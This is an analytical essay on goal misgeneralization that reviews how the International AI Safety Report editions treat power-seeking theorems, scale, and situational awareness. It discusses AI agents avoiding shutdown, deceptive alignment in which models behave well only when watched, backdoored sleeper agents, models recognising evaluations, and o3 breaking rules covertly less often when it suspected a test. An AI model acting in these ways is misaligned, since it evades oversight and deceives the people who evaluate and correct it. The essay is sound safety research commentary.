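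This swap works with any of the n recurrent states that meet the condition, and each swap yields a different goal. So for every goal that favours shutdown, at least n favour avoiding it. The share of goals that lead the agent to avoid shutdown is at least n/(n + 1), which is half for one recurrent state and 99% for ninety-nine. The counting step comes from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), which proves it for a wide range of ways of making decisions.

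The proof is sound, but n/(n + 1) is a share of goals. It becomes a probability only if training is equally likely to produce any goal in the set. The 2025 report calls this assumption wrong, and Krakovna and Kramar list it among their own simplifications. Experiments support the objection. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Both choices fitted its training equally well, but it chose the gem 89% of the time. Training is much more likely to produce some goals than others, even when they all fit the data. Without knowing which ones, we can't tell whether avoiding shutdown is more or less likely than the count suggests.

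The report's other objection, that a model's "goal" cannot yet be observed directly, is more fundamental, because the theorem assumes an agent that has learned a reward function and acts on it in new situations. The experiments on goal misgeneralization do not establish that the systems tested were agents of this kind. The coin agent's two parts valued different things, and Shah and colleagues attribute goals from behaviour alone, so a system can misgeneralize in their sense without being the kind of agent the theorem describes.

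Krakovna and Kramar make other assumptions that limit their result. They assume that the agent can never return from the new situation to any state it met in training, which is a drastic change of circumstances. They also assume that no state has a negative reward. If some did, an agent might prefer shutting down to carrying on. The theorem concerns what an agent would choose, so it leaves open whether the agent could stop people from switching it off.

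*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly finds that theorems of this type can give only limited support to the general claim when they rest on substantial assumptions about goals or environments. But it argues that such theorems are more likely to predict how future agents behave if those agents have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

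## Whether more capable systems misgeneralize less or more

The 2025 report gives a "mixed" verdict on whether more capable systems are less or more prone to goal misgeneralization. This is because generalization problems have typically declined when systems received more feedback or a wider range of examples, but a more capable system could misgeneralize in ways that a weaker one cannot.

Both reasons could be true of the same model, because the hopeful one concerns what goes into training and the worrying one concerns what the system can do afterwards. Researchers loosely use "scale" to mean more varied training data, greater capability or more parameters. Developers often increase all three together, but each could affect misgeneralization differently.

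### More varied data and feedback

The 2025 report cites two papers for its hopeful claim. One is *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, in which Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) returned to the maze game where an agent learned to head for a corner instead of the cheese. They again varied the size of the region near the corner where the cheese could appear during training, then tested the agent with cheese anywhere in the maze.

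Two thirds of the way through training, the researchers showed 300 of the agent's runs to GPT-4 Turbo and asked how the agent's training might fail to carry over to new mazes. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that nothing in training separated the cheese from its location. The researchers then put the cheese in locations all over the maze, recorded 158 runs, and had GPT-4 choose the better run from each of about 1,800 pairs. They trained a reward model on these choices and used it for the rest of the agent's training, which continued in the original mazes.

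The corrected agents did better in the test than ordinary agents for seven region sizes, and about as well for three others. They did no better at size 1, where the agent could not distinguish the cheese from its position. Their advantage shrank with large regions, because the ordinary agent had learned to find the cheese without help. Extra feedback and more varied examples therefore both seem to help, at least in this game.

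GPT-4 was not a very good supervisor. It solved only 10% of the mazes itself, and when asked whether a given path reached the cheese, it was right 77% of the time, where guessing would have scored 50%. Its feedback still helped, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to supervise systems on tasks the supervisor can't do. But Nait El Barj and Sautory write that goal misgeneralization will probably become more of an issue as AI takes on more complex tasks, so it is odd to cite their paper only in support of the hopeful view.

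The other paper, *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, is about how well language models handle unfamiliar text, not about goals. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared thirteen models on seven datasets, training them on one kind of text and testing them on another. For example, models trained to tell favourable from unfavourable film reviews using short reviews by experts were tested on long ones by ordinary viewers. Models that had been pretrained on large amounts of general text coped much better than older designs. When the task was to judge how similar two sentences were, one older model's score fell by over 35% on unfamiliar text, while the score of RoBERTa, a pretrained model, rose slightly.

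RoBERTa also held up better than BERT Large, and one of the biggest differences between them is that RoBERTa learned from more data. This supports the 2025 report's claim about a wider range of examples, though the comparison wasn't controlled. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because BERT learned from roughly 3 billion tokens, while GloVe, a set of word representations used in some of the older models, came from about 840 billion.

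A model that misreads a film review has made an ordinary mistake rather than competently pursued the wrong goal. So the evidence that variety in training reduces *goal* misgeneralization comes mostly from simple games, where researchers knew which feature to vary.

### Larger models

Neither of these papers found that larger models misgeneralize less. Nait El Barj and Sautory did not compare agents of different sizes. Earlier research on image recognition had found that size helped, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that larger versions of BERT and a related model, ALBERT, lost just as much accuracy on unfamiliar text as smaller ones. The 2025 report cites the Hendrycks paper but does not mention this result, which bears more directly on the report's question about capability than the finding on data does. However, BERT and ALBERT are tiny by current standards, so the result is only weak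 evidence about today's models.

A later study comes closer to the question of goals. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained reward models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters to choose which of two responses better follows an instruction, and tested them on 69 changes between training and test data. Most were large changes of subject or format. For instance, after training on Python programming, the largest model judged answers about US history correctly 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

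Other tests checked whether models had learned particular wrong lessons. In one, the instruction was to name an animal that barks and not to answer in capitals, even though answering in capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred disobedient answers when the prompt offered such a reward.

Larger models generalized better across big changes of subject, but on average they did no better on tests of whether they had learned the wrong lesson. Lack of ability doesn't explain most of these failures, because the models could usually do the task well after a little training on the right examples. The models seem to have learned to recognise something that usually accompanied following instructions. Clymer and colleagues suspect it was resemblance to the kind of helpful person common in internet text, but found only weak evidence.

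One of the paper's comparisons uses a crude rule for this task, which is to choose whichever response was more predictable to the model before any training on instructions. The largest reward model matched this rule's choice on 70% of test examples, but matched the correct answer on only 66%. As models got larger, their mistakes overlapped more with the rule's.

Clymer and colleagues therefore give some reason to doubt that size alone will solve the problem, but no reason to think that greater size makes misgeneralization worse on average. Their largest model was only ten times the size of their smallest, and all of them judged responses rather than writing them. The researchers designed the probing tests to expose failures, so the scores don't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

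*Latent Taxonomies* (2026) reports opposite effects for data and model size. The researchers taught language models new facts about things arranged in categories, and measured whether the models extended properties that members of a category shared. Models that had learned more general language beforehand did this more strongly. But larger models did it less when given the same amount of new data, perhaps because they memorized the individual facts so quickly that finding the pattern helped little. The strongest results came from two small models, with 70 million and 1 billion parameters.

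The effect of model size varies with the task. In *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025), accuracy on questions about what people think others believe rose with model size, then levelled off above 80% for models of about 1 billion parameters.

Both studies concern facts or skills, and it isn't clear which result would be better if it also held for goals. A model that memorizes more and generalizes less might fail to extend a refusal to new kinds of harmful request, but it might also be less likely to apply a bad lesson elsewhere. GPT-4o generalized too broadly when it learned to write insecure code and then expressed hostility to humans.

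### When a system can tell that someone is watching

The 2025 report's concern about capability centres on situational awareness, particularly a system's ability to reason about whether anyone is observing it. Even if developers rewarded good behaviour and penalised bad behaviour without ever making a mistake, the rules "behave well" and "behave well when someone is watching" would earn the same feedback. A system that can't tell whether anyone is watching can't follow the second rule, but a more capable system could follow either.

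In the coin game, two goals also earned the same reward in training, but researchers could separate them by moving the coin. Here, developers can't give feedback on behaviour they never observe, so their feedback comes only from situations in which the two rules agree. They could stage situations that appear unobserved, but a system that recognizes the staging would behave well there too. Further training might therefore not remove the conditional rule or even reveal it. The report calls the result deceptive alignment, meaning misalignment that is at least initially hard to detect because the system appears to behave well.

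The report compares this to training a dog. A dog scolded for jumping on the sofa may learn to stay off only when its owner is home. The comparison is helpful, but it makes the argument look more complete than it is, because the dog already wanted to be on the sofa. The argument about feedback shows that training doesn't determine how an AI system behaves when unwatched, but it doesn't explain why the system would behave *badly*. That would take some further cause, such as habits learned from internet text, or earlier rewards for mistakes that raters had missed. Training may also favour behaving well whether or not anyone is watching, because that rule is simpler.

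In January 2025, Bengio's team conceded that the evidence had "not yet shed much light" on how likely this kind of misgeneralization would be in practice. One source they cite, *Taken out of Context* by Lukas Berglund and colleagues (2023), tested whether language models can act on facts learned in training, an ability that situational awareness might require. The researchers trained models on written descriptions of fictional chatbots, such as one that answers in German, without showing them any examples of the behaviour. The models could then act as described, but only when the training data included many rewordings of the descriptions. Larger models did better. The experiment did not test whether a model would use such facts to behave differently when unobserved.

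The report also cites *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when a certain cue appeared. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. This supports the last step of the argument, that training may not remove a conditional rule once a model has it. But the researchers put the rule there deliberately, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training would produce one.

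### How the argument changed between editions

The interim report published by the UK government made the argument more clearly in one way. It distinguished incoherent generalization, in which a system's behaviour breaks down in new situations, from coherent generalization, in which the system still acts competently but perhaps harmfully. According to the report, some recent, more capable systems were less likely to generalize incoherently. The report also described a concern, which it called only hypothesised, that more capable systems have more ways to generalize coherently but differently from what their developers intended.

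In the strict sense, goal misgeneralization includes only coherent failures, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal. Greater capability could therefore reduce the total number of failures while turning some of the remaining ones from harmless confusion into goal misgeneralization.

The sources cited in the interim passage are less convincing than the distinction it draws. For the claim that capable systems generalize less incoherently, the writers cite Hendrycks and colleagues, whose larger models did no better than their smaller ones. For the worry about coherent generalization, they cite Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, whose study of larger agents exploiting flawed rewards concerns misspecification, and Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, whose paper mainly offers an argument about future systems.

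The 2025 edition cites Hendrycks and colleagues for a different claim, that more feedback and more varied examples reduce generalization problems. This fits their findings better, but the hopeful half of the passage no longer addresses whether more capable systems misgeneralize less. The worrying half became more specific because it now includes a mechanism, situational awareness.

The 2026 edition does not repeat these reasons for and against, but it gives situational awareness more attention elsewhere in the chapter. The 2025 edition had described deceptive alignment through situational awareness as something that would become "at least a theoretical possibility" in sufficiently capable systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. One of its examples is OpenAI's o3, which wrote in its reasoning that a task might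 be a test of alignment.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 also says that models can behave differently in training and in deployment, and that some models in experiments have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere. It cautions that behaviour observed in experiments may not carry over to real use, and says research on what causes situational awareness is in its early stages.

### Measuring test recognition

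Researchers have since studied whether larger models are better at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) covers 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and reports that this ability increases regularly with size. The models came from four families, but one of these, LLaMA 3.1, contributed only two sizes, too few to show the shape of a trend. The researchers also left a fifth family, Qwen, out of the main analysis because its results looked anomalous. They had a plausible reason, since other studies had suggested that Qwen models had seen test questions during training, but leaving out a family that doesn't fit makes the trend look more predictable.

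*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) includes Qwen and finds no such regularity. The researchers used probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether it is processing a test. A score of 0.5 means the probe does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates tests from other prompts perfectly.

| Model family | Parameters | Best probe score |
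|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.711 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.792 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.754 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.660 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.586 |

As the models get larger, the score goes up and down in Qwen and falls steadily in Gemma 2. The paper describes the score as a measure of test awareness, so the Gemma 2 result could mean that larger Gemma models are less aware of tests. It could also mean they store the information in a form that a simple probe can't read. Either way, parameter count is a poor guide to test recognition in models of this size, which are far smaller than the leading ones.

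Asking models directly avoids having to read their internal activity. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave leading models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92. Gemini could therefore already tell the two apart quite well when asked, though this doesn't show that it would raise the question unprompted.

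The more important question is whether recognising a test changes what a model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert rule-breaking, and the rate in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often remarked in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers manipulated this awareness, models broke the rules less often if they recognised the test than if they didn't. The researchers therefore could not rule out that this recognition explained part of the improvement.

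That is close to the pattern the 2025 report described as possible, and it is stronger evidence than anything the report could cite. But it doesn't establish that the models learned to behave well only under observation. They might have treated an obviously artificial scenario differently for other reasons, and nobody has shown that the difference came from correct feedback. The experiment also didn't compare otherwise similar models of different capability, so it doesn't show whether more capable models are more likely to behave this way.
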